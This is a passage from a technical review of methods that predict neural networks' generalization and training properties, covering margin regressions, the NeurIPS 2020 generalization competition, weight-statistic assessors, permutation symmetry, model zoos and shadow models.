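| Best single layer | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Best single statistic at each layer | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

These are strong results. Predictions from five numbers based on an earlier margin measure, defined only at the output layer, reached an R² of 0.70 on the convolutional networks. But predictions with an R² of 0.81 still have a typical error of about 44% of the standard deviation of the gaps, and those with an R² of 0.96 have a typical error of 20%.

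Normalization helps less than the argument for it suggests, perhaps because the regression uses logarithms. Rescaling a layer adds the same constant to the logarithms of all five of its statistics, and the regression can cancel that constant if the layer's coefficients sum to zero. A formula that simply averages the margins cannot cancel the effect of rescaling this way.

The way the populations were built also made the assessor's task somewhat easier. To get a wide range of gaps, Jiang and colleagues trained some convolutional networks with 20% wrong labels and heavily penalized large weights in others, which lowered those networks' training accuracy and therefore their gap. Training accuracy alone might therefore predict part of the gap, but their main comparison doesn't include it as a baseline. They also fitted a separate regression to each population, so the results don't show whether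 coefficients learned from one network design work on another.

### A competition with hidden networks

The 2020 competition "Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning", held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, set a harder test. Entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training data and returned a single number, called a complexity measure. The number only had to rank the networks correctly by generalization gap, not equal the gap itself.

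Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, count 550 networks in eight tasks. Each task is a set of networks trained on one dataset with different settings. Entrants could download two tasks, with 150 networks in total. The organisers scored submissions on two more during the development phase and kept the last four for the final ranking.

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020) explains that many measures work on only one dataset or respond to only one kind of change, such as depth. Hidden tasks show whether a measure works on new tasks, and they make it harder to tune a measure to particular networks. The competition's organisers trained the hidden networks from scratch so that nobody could find them online, and ran the submitted code without internet access.

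If deeper networks in a task tend to have smaller gaps, an entry that only counts layers will order many pairs correctly. To deal with this additional shortcut, the organisers used conditional mutual information, which measures how much an entry's ordering reduces uncertainty about the true ordering when some of the training settings are already known.

The calculation starts with a choice of settings to hold fixed, for example learning rate and depth. With two values of each, the networks fall into four groups. Within each group, the scorer takes every pair of networks and notes which has the larger gap (V_g) and which has the larger complexity measure (V_μ). The mutual information I is the amount by which knowing V_μ reduces the uncertainty about V_g. The scorer averages it over the groups and divides by H, the uncertainty there was to begin with, which gives a value between 0 and 1. The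 scorer then repeats this for other choices of settings O, including none at all, and keeps the lowest value:

J = min over O of I(V_g ; V_μ | O) / H(V_g | O)

The final score is the average of J over the tasks, usually multiplied by 100. An entry that counts layers scores zero, because it gives every network in a group of equal depth the same value. VC dimension, a classical measure of a network design's complexity, also scores 0.00 on both public tasks.

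The scores look low because a measure that orders 75% of the pairs correctly in every group scores only about 19, and one that orders 90% correctly scores about 53. Mutual information also ignores direction, so a measure that got every pair backwards would score 100. The method can hold fixed only the settings that the organisers varied and recorded.

### What the winners measured

The winners, Natekar and Sharma (2020), describe their method in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*. Their best entry multiplies the Davies–Bouldin index by an error rate on blended images. The index measures how well a layer's activations cluster by class. For two classes, it adds the spread of each cluster and divides the sum by the distance between their centres. For the error rate, the code averages two training images of the same class and checks whether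 the network still recognises the class.

Natekar and Sharma also entered two measures based on hidden-layer margins, one using blended images and the other using images altered by changes such as flipping or adjusting the contrast. The runners-up measured how well each network performed on altered training images. The table gives the average scores.

| Entry | Development tasks | Final tasks |
|---|---|---|
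| Clustering × errors on blended images | 19.94 | 22.92 |
| Margins of blended images | 31.56 | 13.93 |
| Margins of altered images | 30.09 | 9.29 |
| Runners-up | 38.98 | 10.16 |

Of these four entries, the one with the lowest score in development came first on the final tasks, while the highest scorer in development came third. The winning measure had scored 0.00 on one of the two public tasks. Its scores on the four final tasks ranged from 9.24 to 43.99, or very roughly 68% to 87% of pairs ordered correctly. The competition showed most clearly that a measure's success on a few sets of networks is a poor predictor of its success on others.

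The competition provides much less evidence about trained assessors, because many entries, including the winning one, were fixed formulas. Natekar and Sharma replaced the regression of Jiang and colleagues with a plain average of the margins because they argued that a user may have no population to train on. The organisers did allow trained methods. Mežnar and Škrlj (2020), who placed eighth, came closer to a trained assessor in *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning* by searching automatically for the combination of simple measures that worked best on the networks provided.

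The organisers later released all the networks, which makes subsequent scores harder to trust. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021) tracks how accuracy falls as training images are blended more heavily, and its measure averages a score of 24.18 on the competition's final tasks. But *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* points out that this and other later papers don't appear to have set those tasks aside for testing while developing their methods. Even during the competition, each team had three tries at the final tasks, and the runners-up used theirs on different settings of their method.

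Mouton and colleagues tested input margins separately from hidden-layer margins and found that ordinary input margins mostly fail to predict generalization. The nearest boundary often lies in a direction in which real images don't vary, such as brightening border pixels that are black in every training image. When they measured input margins only along the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most, these margins became predictive and generally predicted generalization better than hidden-layer margins. So the hidden layers may not be essential, although Jiang and colleagues had found them crucial to their regression.

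### When the trend reverses

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, examined the 150 public networks with formulas that use only the weights. One measures scale by averaging the logarithms of the layers' spectral norms (the most that a weight matrix can stretch an input). Another measures shape with an exponent, alpha, that describes how quickly large values in a weight matrix's spectrum become rarer as they increase.

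In one of the two tasks, both measures changed direction depending on how the networks were grouped. Among networks of equal depth, those with larger norms were more accurate. When Martin and Mahoney pooled all depths, those with larger norms were less accurate. Alpha did the opposite, falling with accuracy within each group and rising with it overall. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Six invented networks show how it comes about:

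| Network | Depth | Norm | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shallow | 6 | 80% |
| B | Shallow | 7 | 81% |
| C | Shallow | 8 | 82% |
| D | Deep | 2 | 90% |
| E | Deep | 3 | 91% |
| F | Deep | 4 | 92% |

Among networks of the same depth, accuracy rises by one point with each unit of norm, a correlation of +1. Across all six networks, the correlation is −0.85 because the deep networks have smaller norms and higher accuracy. Someone who used the trend across all six to choose a deep network would pick D, the least accurate of the three.

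A trained assessor would make the same mistake if the norm were its only input. If its summary also included depth, it could learn the rule "74 plus the norm, plus 14 if deep", which fits all six networks exactly. The competition's score would have revealed the problem. The norm scores 100 with depth held fixed but about 3 with nothing held fixed, and the competition uses the lower value. That low score alone would not have shown that the norm works perfectly at a given depth, and Martin and Mahoney set the official score aside largely for this reason.

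They conclude that scale captures large differences in design and shape captures differences in training settings. Their older measure, AlphaHat, weights one by the other and removes the reversal. This result is encouraging but not independent evidence, since they developed AlphaHat themselves and introduced alpha as a separate quality measure after a first look at the same data. Many of the networks in the other task also seem overtrained, with test accuracy dropping as training accuracy approaches 100%.

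### Averages and worst cases

A measure can also fail even when the overall trend holds. If it orders every pair of networks correctly in 19 settings and every pair incorrectly in a twentieth, its average error is only 5%. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a theory of generalization should be judged by the setting where it performs worst.

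Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs of networks. The networks in a pair shared all their settings except one, such as depth or the number of training images. For each change in a setting, they trained ten networks with each of the two values, compared them in pairs, and counted how often a measure wrongly predicted which network had the larger generalization gap. They discarded comparisons in which the gaps differed by no more than random noise.

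Each of the 24 measures was wrong every time for at least one change. Judging a measure by its worst case is severe, so Dziugaite and colleagues also report how the errors are distributed. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of adding training data, but many failed in most cases when depth changed. One of the better measures, based on how little the network's performance suffers when its weights are disturbed, did well when depth went from three to four but failed completely from four to five. The effects of changing width were hard to predict partly because they were so small. Only 328 of 4,000 width changes affected the gap by more than the noise.

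The measures were formulas, many derived from theory, so their failures don't directly show that a regression on margins would fail. But the same method of testing applies, since an average R² like those of Jiang and colleagues could also hide settings in which the assessor always errs. Dziugaite and colleagues suggest that future work could fit new measures to do well in the worst case, which would amount to training an assessor with a different target.

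### Work since 2025

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, add to the doubts about fixed formulas. They argue that many measures computed on trained networks are fragile, meaning that a small adjustment to training changes them greatly but barely affects the network's performance. They trained a standard 50-layer residual network on pictures of clothing and computed its path norm, which combines the weights along every route from input to output. With one optimizer, the norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as they added training data. With another, it was near 0.1 and went both up and down. Reducing the second optimizer's learning rate brought the norm back above 100,000. The test error hardly changed, and dividing the norm by the margin didn't fix the problem.

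Another measure, regarded as one of the most reliable, was steadier but gave almost the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, even though the networks' error rates on them clearly differ. Zhang and Louis had more success with a bound that depends on how likely random weights are to fit the training data, not on the trained weights. The choice of optimizer therefore doesn't affect the bound, but this also means the bound can't detect any effect the optimizer has on generalization or help choose between two trained versions of the same network.

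Researchers still disagree about which layers to use. *Maximize margins for robust splicing detection* (2025) studies networks that detect doctored photographs. Across 20 kinds of image processing, it reports a clear correlation between margins and the generalization gap at the first and last hidden layers and none in between. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) measures how many dimensions a layer's activations effectively occupy, and reports that this number's correlation with generalization grows steadily with depth. These differences may reflect the different networks and statistics, but they leave no general rule for choosing layers.

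*Neural Expansion* (2026) connects the lead of the correct class to a new quantity, the "generalization interval", which is like a margin measured in a chosen direction. Under a linear approximation, a larger lead guarantees a larger interval. The practical motive hasn't changed. *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks* (2026) notes that with a reliable predictor, developers could train on the labelled data they now hold back for testing.

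No measure has yet proved reliable enough for that across designs, datasets and training methods. The best evidence for a trained assessor of the gap is still the regression on margins, but it covers only new networks from the same population the assessor was trained on. Someone training hundreds of similar networks could measure the gap on some of them and then use the regression to rank them all. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trains an assessor for reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, and uses an agent's weights to predict how well it will score in new environments.

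## Reading weights: predicting accuracy and training settings

An assessor that reads weights needs no images, unlike the assessors of invariance and of the generalization gap. The main test of this approach is still the study by Unterthiner and colleagues, which used 56 statistics per network.

Their networks had three convolutional layers of 16 filters each and a final layer with one output for each of ten classes. The four datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and grayscale versions of CIFAR10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The randomly drawn settings included the optimizer, learning rate, starting values and amount of training data. Networks this small are poor classifiers, and the best reached 56% accuracy on CIFAR10 and 78% on SVHN.

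For each dataset, half of the networks were used to fit 1,000 versions of each learner and choose one. Only the chosen version was then tested on the other half. The learners were a linear model (a weighted sum mapped to the range from 0 to 1), the set of decision trees, and a neural network. Given the 56 statistics of the CIFAR10 networks, they reached an R² of 0.727, 0.984 and 0.980, respectively. The weights clearly carry information about accuracy, but a linear learner can't capture all of it.

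The table gives the R² of the tree learner with different inputs.

| Input | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 statistics, computed layer by layer | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| All 4,970 weights | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| The final layer's 170 weights | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.969 | 0.967 |
| Total absolute size of each layer's weights and biases (8 numbers) | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.960 | 0.967 |
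| 7 statistics of all the weights together | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
| Training settings, without any weights | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.935 |

The learners predicted better from the 56 statistics than from the full list of weights, even though the statistics are computed from that list. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest that the learners can't compute these statistics themselves, because finding a quartile means sorting thousands of numbers. A learner with 56 inputs also needs fewer examples than one with 4,970.

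### What the high score consists of

R² measures improvement over a constant guess, which is a weak baseline here. The last row of the table gives a stronger one, prediction from the training settings alone. On CIFAR10 the settings give an R² of 0.934, which leaves 6.6% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, while the 56 weight statistics leave 1.6%. The weights therefore contain information that the settings don't, but a developer with a good record of the training runs could already have predicted most of the differences in accuracy. The weights are more useful to a user whose network is undocumented.

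Many of the networks also learned nothing. On three of the four datasets, the most common accuracy was around 10%, which is what guessing gives with ten classes. Failed networks are easy to recognise. All biases started at zero, and in the CIFAR10 networks trained with the popular optimizers Adam and RMSProp, the largest final-layer bias stayed below 0.1 in every network that performed near chance and rose above 0.1 in all the others. Much of the spread in accuracy comes from the difference between failed and successful networks, so recognising failures accounts for a good part of an assessor's R².

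The published squared errors imply that predicted accuracy is typically off by about 1.5 percentage points on CIFAR10 and 2.5 points on MNIST. R² is still higher on MNIST because accuracies vary more there. The predictions are precise enough to identify bad networks, but not to choose between two good ones that differ by a point.

### Moving the assessor to other networks

Unterthiner and colleagues then applied each assessor, unchanged, to the networks trained on the other three datasets. The predicted accuracies were often far off, as expected, because most MNIST networks exceed 60% accuracy and no CIFAR10 network does. The rankings transferred better, as measured by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Within one dataset, tau was between 0.85 and 0.93. Across datasets, it ranged from 0.60, for an assessor trained on SVHN networks and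 applied to MNIST networks, to 0.80, for one trained on MNIST networks and applied to CIFAR10 networks. Ignoring ties, these cross-dataset values mean that 80% to 90% of pairs were in the right order.

This is a good result for an assessor whose training did not include this dataset, although recognising failed networks probably helps here too. It also fits the idea that training leaves similar patterns in the weights whatever the pictures show.

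The assessor's predictions suffered more when the design of the networks changed. Unterthiner and colleagues tested it on 216 residual networks trained on colour CIFAR10, from the collection that Jiang and colleagues had built for their margin study. They used only the 14 statistics of the final layer, which exist for a network of any depth. Tau between the predictions and test accuracy was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 for three widths of network. Tau with training accuracy was higher each time, at 0.30, 0.62 and 0.50. The small networks the assessor had learned from never overfitted, so their training and test accuracies were practically the same and it could not learn to tell the two apart. It probably learned to recognise successful training rather than good performance on new data.

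### Which training settings leave a trace

If training settings determine a network's accuracy, and its weights can be used to predict that accuracy, the weights may also be useful for predicting the settings. Eilertsen and colleagues tested this with 16,000 image classifiers trained on five datasets. They saved each network at 20 points during training, giving 320,000 snapshots. Of the networks, 13,000 varied in design and had between about 20,000 and 390,000 weights each. The other 3,000 shared one design with 92,868 weights. Before fitting any assessor, they dropped the networks that had failed to learn, so the results don't depend on the easy task of telling failed networks from successful ones.

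They wrote out each network as one long list, layer by layer. Each layer's filter weights came first, then its biases, then the numbers from batch normalization, a step that rescales a layer's activations and keeps a running average of them. One assessor received the whole list. Another received only 5,000 consecutive numbers from a random place in it, on average about 5% of a network. This second assessor was a convolutional network, which slid its filters along the excerpt as an image classifier slides them across a picture. It was not given the assessed network's design or the excerpt's position in the list.

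Even so, it did very well compared with the assessors that used whole networks, partly because it had more networks to learn from. The method for choosing the starting values was the easiest setting to recover, followed by the activation function (the fixed function after each layer) and the optimizer. The training dataset was harder to recover, though it was easier to identify from the convolutional layers than from the later ones. The size of the convolutional filters could be partly recovered even from the later layers, which have no such filters. Longer excerpts helped, but accuracy grew only about as fast as the logarithm of their length, between 100 and 20,000 numbers.

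Of the six settings tested on whole networks, batch size (the number of examples the network processes before each adjustment) was the only one that no assessor could predict with fairly high accuracy.

Success at predicting how the starting weights were set is less impressive than it sounds, because the four methods differ so much that their networks should be easy to tell apart. One method set every weight to 0.1, another drew the weights from a wide normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the other two scaled the weights to the size of the layer. These differences fade during training, fastest in the first and last layers, where the weights move away from their starting values most quickly.

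For some settings, the researchers could identify which statistics an assessor relied on. They used a linear classifier on 480 layer-by-layer statistics and looked at which ones had the largest coefficients. For the dataset, these were the extremes of the differences between neighbouring weights in the first layer's filters. This makes sense because those filters detect edges, and house numbers have different edges from clothes. For the optimizer, the largest coefficients were for the biases in the convolutional layers, and for the activation function, they were for the running averages in the later layers. But other parts of the network also contain useful information. In a preliminary experiment, removing all biases and batch normalization numbers hardly affected the assessors that used short excerpts.

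Ateniese and colleagues started a line of attacks that aim to infer what was in a model's training dataset. Recovering the dataset's name is a mild version of this.

### The order of hidden units is arbitrary

A flattened list of weights has an awkward property: very different lists can describe the same network. Take a network with one input, two hidden units, one output and no biases. The units are ReLUs, meaning that they replace negative values with zero. The incoming weights are (2, −1) and the outgoing weights are (3, 5). At an input of 1, the output is

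3 × max(0, 2) + 5 × max(0, −1) = 3 × 2 + 5 × 0 = 6

Swapping the two units, with each keeping its own connections, changes the incoming weights to (−1, 2) and the outgoing weights to (5, 3). The output is still 5 × 0 + 3 × 2 = 6, and it stays the same for every other input too, because addition doesn't depend on order. However, the flattened list changes from (2, −1, 3, 5) to (−1, 2, 5, 3), with a different number in every position.

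Han and colleagues write this permutation symmetry as f(ρ(θ); x) = f(θ; x), where ρ reorders the weights θ and x is any input. A layer of n units has n! possible orders. The small networks of Unterthiner and colleagues have three layers of 16 filters, so the weights of each network can be listed in (16!)³, or about 9 × 10³⁹, equivalent ways. An assessor that treats each position in the list as a meaningful quantity has to learn from examples that the positions have no fixed meaning.

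The problem is clear in a collection of 50,360 networks that Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022) published for this kind of research in *Model Zoos*. A "model zoo" is a population of such networks. For most of their datasets, they trained two versions of the same zoo with the same range of settings. One version used the same ten seeds, the numbers that fix a computer's random choices, for every combination of settings, while the other used new seeds each time. Two networks with the same seed and the same method for choosing starting values begin as identical copies, so the third unit in one tends to match the third unit in the other, but networks with different seeds have no such link.

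They then fitted linear assessors to the raw weights and to layer-by-layer statistics. The table shows R² for predicting accuracy and how often the assessors correctly identified the starting method from four options.

| Zoo and property | Raw weights, same seeds | Raw weights, random seeds | Statistics, same seeds | Statistics, random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, accuracy | 0.67 | −0.11 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
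| CIFAR10, accuracy | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| STL-10 (photographs), accuracy | 0.76 | −0.09 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| MNIST, starting method | 94% | 43% | 80% | 78% |
| STL-10, starting method | 98% | 41% | 91% | 94% |

When networks start from random seeds, predictions from raw weights can be worse than guessing the average, while predictions from the statistics are barely affected. Raw weights give good results when the networks share seeds, but this is of little practical use. The assessor can learn to recognise ten starting points, but nobody can ensure that someone else's network began from one of them.

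Raw weights worked much better for Unterthiner and colleagues, with an R² of at least 0.97. They used trees instead of a linear learner, and had many more networks. The networks' final layer probably helped as well. Each of its ten outputs stands for a fixed class, so their order can't change and each bias means the same thing in every network. Predictions from that layer alone were almost as good as those from the full list of weights.

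### Summary statistics and sorting

The simplest remedy is to compute only quantities that don't depend on order. In the example, the incoming weights have a mean of 0.5 and the outgoing weights a mean of 4, both before and after the swap. Their variances and quartiles don't change either.

The drawback is that statistics don't show which weights belong together. Suppose a different network has the same incoming weights (2, −1) but outgoing weights (5, 3). At an input of 1, its output is 5 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 10 instead of 6, yet all its layer statistics are identical to those of the original network.

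This loss seems to matter little for predicting accuracy, at least among normally trained networks. Unterthiner and colleagues tested an assessor that takes all 4,970 weights of a CIFAR10 network as input. When they shuffled the individual filter weights within each convolutional layer, the predicted accuracy changed by only 1.3 points on average. Shuffling within the final layer changed it by 5.9 points. Unlike swapping whole units, this shuffling ruins a network, so a correct assessor would have predicted much lower accuracy. The assessor seems to have relied mainly on the size and spread of the weights in each layer.

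Weight statistics also have the scaling problem that Jiang and colleagues corrected for in their margins. Rescaling two neighbouring layers in opposite directions changes the statistics but not the network's answers. When Unterthiner and colleagues multiplied all of a network's weights and biases by 0.1, the predicted accuracy moved by 11 points. They say this scaling does not affect a ReLU network's actual accuracy, but that is strictly true only if there are no biases after the first layer.

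Sorting the values within each layer in ascending order keeps more information, because no individual value disappears. Both orderings of the original network become (−1, 2, 3, 5), but so does the network with outgoing weights (5, 3). Reading the sorted list back as a network gives an output of 3 × 0 + 5 × 2 = 10. Sorting has turned the original into the other network because it loses the connection between the numbers. Researchers have also tried sorting in trojan detection.

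A more careful version sorts whole units by their incoming weight, keeping each unit's outgoing weight with it. The original network becomes (−1, 2, 5, 3) and the other one (−1, 2, 3, 5), so the two stay distinct. However, if two units have incoming weights of 2.00 and 2.01, a tiny adjustment can reverse their order and rearrange the list, although the network has hardly changed. Real units also have many incoming weights, so the builder has to pick a rule, such as sorting by their sum.

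Instead of sorting, one can line up each network's units with those of a reference network. Git Re-Basin does this so that the weights of separately trained networks can be averaged. The method may not carry over to newer designs such as transformers, which today's language models use. Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025) applied it to transformer image classifiers in *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*. Most of these networks classified 70% to 85% of images correctly. When networks with different pre-training were aligned and averaged, no combination exceeded 1%, which is chance level with 100 classes. Falk and colleagues say that alignment may work less well on transformers, but also that averaging many networks at once may be too difficult. The result is a reason for caution about alignment, but it doesn't show that alignment can't help an assessor.

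### Encoders that respect the symmetry

A set-based encoder treats a layer as an unordered collection of units. It describes each unit by all its weights, applies the same learned function φ to every unit, adds up the results, and passes the sum to a second learned function:

summary = ρ( Σᵤ φ(incoming weights of u, outgoing weights of u) )

Here ρ is the second function, not a reordering. The sum is the same in any order. The original network is the set {(2, 3), (−1, 5)} and the other is {(2, 5), (−1, 3)}. If φ is the outgoing weight times max(0, incoming weight), the sums are 6 and 10, which are the two networks' outputs. Training would have to find a useful φ, but a set-based encoder can separate networks that statistics and plain sorting cannot. It must keep each unit's incoming and outgoing weights together, however. An encoder that pools the incoming weights {2, −1} and the outgoing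 weights {3, 5} separately would, like sorting, fail to distinguish these two networks.

Unterthiner and colleagues proposed this approach as a next step for predicting accuracy, and Ganju and colleagues (2018) had already used it to infer properties of training data. It is harder to apply to deeper networks because a unit's outgoing weights follow the order of the next layer's units, which is also arbitrary. The encoder must therefore either pool over the next layer as well or pass information from layer to layer, and pooling loses some information about which units are connected.

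Other encoders build the symmetry into every step. One family treats the network as a graph, with units as points and weights as links. The encoder gives each unit a short list of numbers and updates it several times, using the lists of the connected units and the weights on the links. Because the same rule applies to every unit in a layer, swapping two of them swaps their lists and changes nothing else, a property called equivariance. The encoder then adds up the lists, so the final summary doesn't depend on the order of the units.

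Han and colleagues trace this line of work from Navon and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues in 2023 to the graph encoders of Kofinas and colleagues and Lim and colleagues. These encoders take in every weight and connection and discard only the order of the units, but they are more complicated than a table of quartiles and have many parameters of their own to fit. The builder also has to work out the symmetries of each type of layer. In a transformer, for example, whole attention heads (groups of units that work in parallel) can be swapped without changing the output.

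### Learned weight embeddings

The remedies so far need a label for every network in the population, whereas weight embeddings are learned mostly without labels. *Hyper-Representations* (Schürholt, 2024), a doctoral thesis from the University of St.Gallen, develops these embeddings for analysing networks and generating new ones.

The method trains an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder compresses a network's weights into a much shorter list of numbers, called an embedding or hyper-representation, and the decoder rebuilds the weights from it. Training minimizes the squared difference between the original and rebuilt weights, which requires no labels. The last step uses labels to fit a simple model that predicts the network's accuracy, stage of training or a training setting from the embedding.

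A later version called SANE handles larger networks. It cuts each layer into pieces of equal length, called tokens, and encodes a limited number of them at a time. This produces one embedding per token, and the user can keep the embeddings as a sequence or average them into one.

These encoders don't have permutation symmetry built in. They are trained on reordered copies of the same network, so they learn to give equivalent versions similar, but not necessarily identical, embeddings. An embedding keeps the information that helps rebuild the weights, which may not be the information that determines accuracy. Averaging the tokens also loses differences between parts of the network.

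### Larger and more varied zoos

Early zoos consisted mainly of tiny networks, so it was unclear whether the results would hold for realistic ones. Schürholt and colleagues' 2022 collection included three zoos of ResNet-18, a standard network with 11 million weights. Linear assessors using layer statistics predicted these networks' accuracy with an R² of 0.96 to 0.97. But the networks differed only in their seeds, and the fully trained ones were almost equally accurate, with a mean of 92.1% and a standard deviation of 0.2 points on CIFAR10. The test must have included networks at many stages of training, since the assessors also had to predict the number of completed training rounds, or epochs. Most of the R² therefore probably comes from distinguishing early snapshots from late ones.

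The zoos of 2025 contain fewer but larger networks, which were varied more deliberately. Falk and colleagues trained 250 vision transformers, ten from scratch and 240 by training those ten further. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues, 2025) presents twelve zoos with about 2,500 networks, which have from 11,000 to 900 million weights. They include GPT-2-type language models and networks that solve equations from physics. In most of the zoos, the researchers varied the width of the networks and the amount of noise in training so that each zoo would contain underfitted, overfitted and well-trained networks.

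A pilot experiment used linear assessors fitted to layer statistics of the ResNet-18 zoos. The table gives R² on held-out networks. Sharpness measures how steeply the error rises when the weights move away from their trained values. Connectivity measures whether a path of low error links two separately trained networks.

| Training data | Test accuracy | Generalization gap | Sharpness | Connectivity |
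|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.79 | −2.93 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

An R² around 0.9 for accuracy is encouraging for networks of practical size, especially from a linear learner, which was by far the weakest kind in the study of small networks. But a good result on one dataset doesn't guarantee a good result on another. On CIFAR-10, the R² of −2.93 means that the assessor's squared error was almost four times that of a constant guess.

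Training settings may confound the results here too. Width and noise affect both the statistics of the weights and the accuracy. An assessor could infer the width from the weights and predict accuracy from that, without detecting anything about the quality of the individual network. Comparing it with an assessor that receives only the settings, as in the first table, would show how much the weights add.

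The generalization gap is harder to predict than accuracy in three of the four zoos and about equally hard in the fourth. It was also harder to predict in 2022, with an R² of only 0.09 to 0.47 for the small networks with varied settings. Regressions on margins did better on other residual networks, so the training images may well contain information about overfitting that simple weight statistics miss, but the populations of networks differ too much for a firm conclusion.

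### Do learned encoders beat simple statistics?

Classifiers that read all the weights are not clearly better than those that use layer statistics, and the difference depends on the task. The small networks of Unterthiner and colleagues leave little room for improvement, because the statistics already explain nearly all the variation in accuracy. Eilertsen and colleagues found that, on whole networks, a linear classifier using layer statistics came close to a deep network using all the weights, especially for predicting the dataset, the optimizer and the activation function. The deep network was far better on excerpts of 5,000 weights, because statistics are useful when they describe a known layer, and the position of each excerpt was unknown.

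Schürholt and colleagues report that earlier embeddings, called hyper-representations, predicted the properties of networks better than either raw weights or statistics. Städeli, Meynent and colleagues (2026) present a less one-sided comparison in *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training*, where they predict how accurate an unfinished network will become. Developers often train many candidates and stop the weak ones early to save computing time. Stopping those with the lowest current accuracy can eliminate a slow starter that would have overtaken the others later.

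Städeli and colleagues used nine zoos with complete records of training. At each decision point, their assessors received some combination of the accuracy and loss so far, the statistics of the current and preceding weights, and SANE embeddings of the same weights. The assessors predicted accuracy either five epochs later or at the end of training. Weight statistics worked best for predicting five epochs ahead, and embeddings for predicting final accuracy. The embeddings had one advantage, because the researchers also tried them with two learners designed for sequences of tokens, which can't use a single list of statistics.

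They then replayed the recorded runs and stopped the candidates with the lowest predictions every five epochs. In the zoos of small convolutional networks, current accuracy was a good guide, and the best survivor was only slightly worse than the best network. Final accuracy varied much more among the residual networks and vision transformers, with standard deviations of up to 23 points. Current accuracy alone was less reliable for these, but with predictions of final accuracy, the best survivor was almost as good as the best network. This is probably the most practical use of a weight-reading assessor so far. A developer can't use it for the first few runs, though, because the assessor has to learn from finished runs in the same zoo.

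Embeddings can also take in information that no table of quartiles contains. Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCLIP*, train a SANE encoder for networks together with a second encoder for samples of images, so that a network and its training data end up close together. For a piece of a network with embedding z, the added training objective is to minimise

−log [ exp(s(z, e)) / Σⱼ exp(s(z, eⱼ)) ]

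where e is the embedding of the right dataset, the eⱼ are those of all the datasets in the current batch, and s measures similarity. With two datasets, a similarity of 2 to the right one and 0 to the wrong one gives a value of 0.13. Equal similarities give 0.69. Training therefore pulls matching pairs together and pushes the others apart.

In a collection of small convolutional networks trained on 20 datasets, the researchers identified each network's training dataset from the networks with the most similar embeddings. They were right in 77% of cases with an ordinary embedding and 98% with the aligned one. A large improvement was to be expected, because the aligned encoder had been trained to match networks to these same datasets. Both figures come from learned embeddings, so they don't show how well layer statistics would do.

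A harder test used ResNet-18 networks and datasets that were new to the encoders. Given a sample of images, the method picked the network whose embedding was closest. The chosen networks were right 26.3% of the time on the new data, about the same as the 25.8% for those chosen by an older method. After one epoch of further training, the figures were 55.6% and 43.2%. The alignment seems to find networks that adapt quickly to new data, but not ones that already work well on it. Asefaw and colleagues also note that each of their encoders handles only one network design. Layer statistics have a similar limitation, because the length of the list depends on the number of layers. However, computing them for a new design takes seconds, while training a new encoder requires a new zoo.

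## Reading answers to chosen queries: shadow models, training data and trojans

An assessor can also work from a network's answers to chosen inputs, which a user can collect without the weights file. Reordering a layer's units or rescaling its weights doesn't change these answers, so this approach avoids the symmetries that complicate reading the weights.

Researchers have used this method to study properties that, unlike accuracy or training settings, a builder can't simply measure or write down. For example, a builder can't look up whether a stranger's network contains a trojan, or what share of the people in its training data were women. Builders therefore usually train shadow models, which are new networks for which the answer is known. Shadow models can be used with any kind of summary, including weights.

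### How shadow models supply the labels

Suppose someone wants to know whether a smile detector learned from photographs of 70% men or of equal numbers of men and women. Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons Learned*, use this example to set out the procedure:

1. The builder collects similar photographs and assembles two datasets, one with 70% men and one with 50%.
2. The builder trains many shadow models on each dataset, with the same design as the smile detector and new random starting weights each time.
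3. Each shadow model takes the label of its dataset, "70%" or "50%".
4. The builder summarizes every shadow model and fits a classifier that predicts the label from the summary.
5. The builder computes the same summary for the smile detector and applies the classifier to it.

To choose among k possible shares, the builder needs k datasets and k groups of shadow models.

The labels are certain because the builder chose them, but the two groups may also differ in some other way. If one dataset is larger or has more smiling faces, the classifier can learn to detect that difference instead of the share of men.

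Ateniese and colleagues, who introduced the procedure, found that a narrower summary can work better. In their accent experiment, they compared a recogniser trained only on Indian speakers with 100 recognisers trained without any, and kept the five speech sounds whose models differed most. Using only these sounds raised their decision tree's accuracy from 91% to 97% (306 of 314 cases) and reduced its size from more than 800 nodes to 21. The gain is larger than it looks, because always giving the more common answer would have been right in about 55% of cases in the five-sound test, compared with 76% in the test with all the sounds.

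### Inferring the make-up of the training data

*Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs* (Ganju, 2018) extended the procedure to deep neural networks. The assessor takes the weights as input. Ganju compared presenting them as a sorted list, as a graph, and as a set of units for each layer, and found that the sets worked best.

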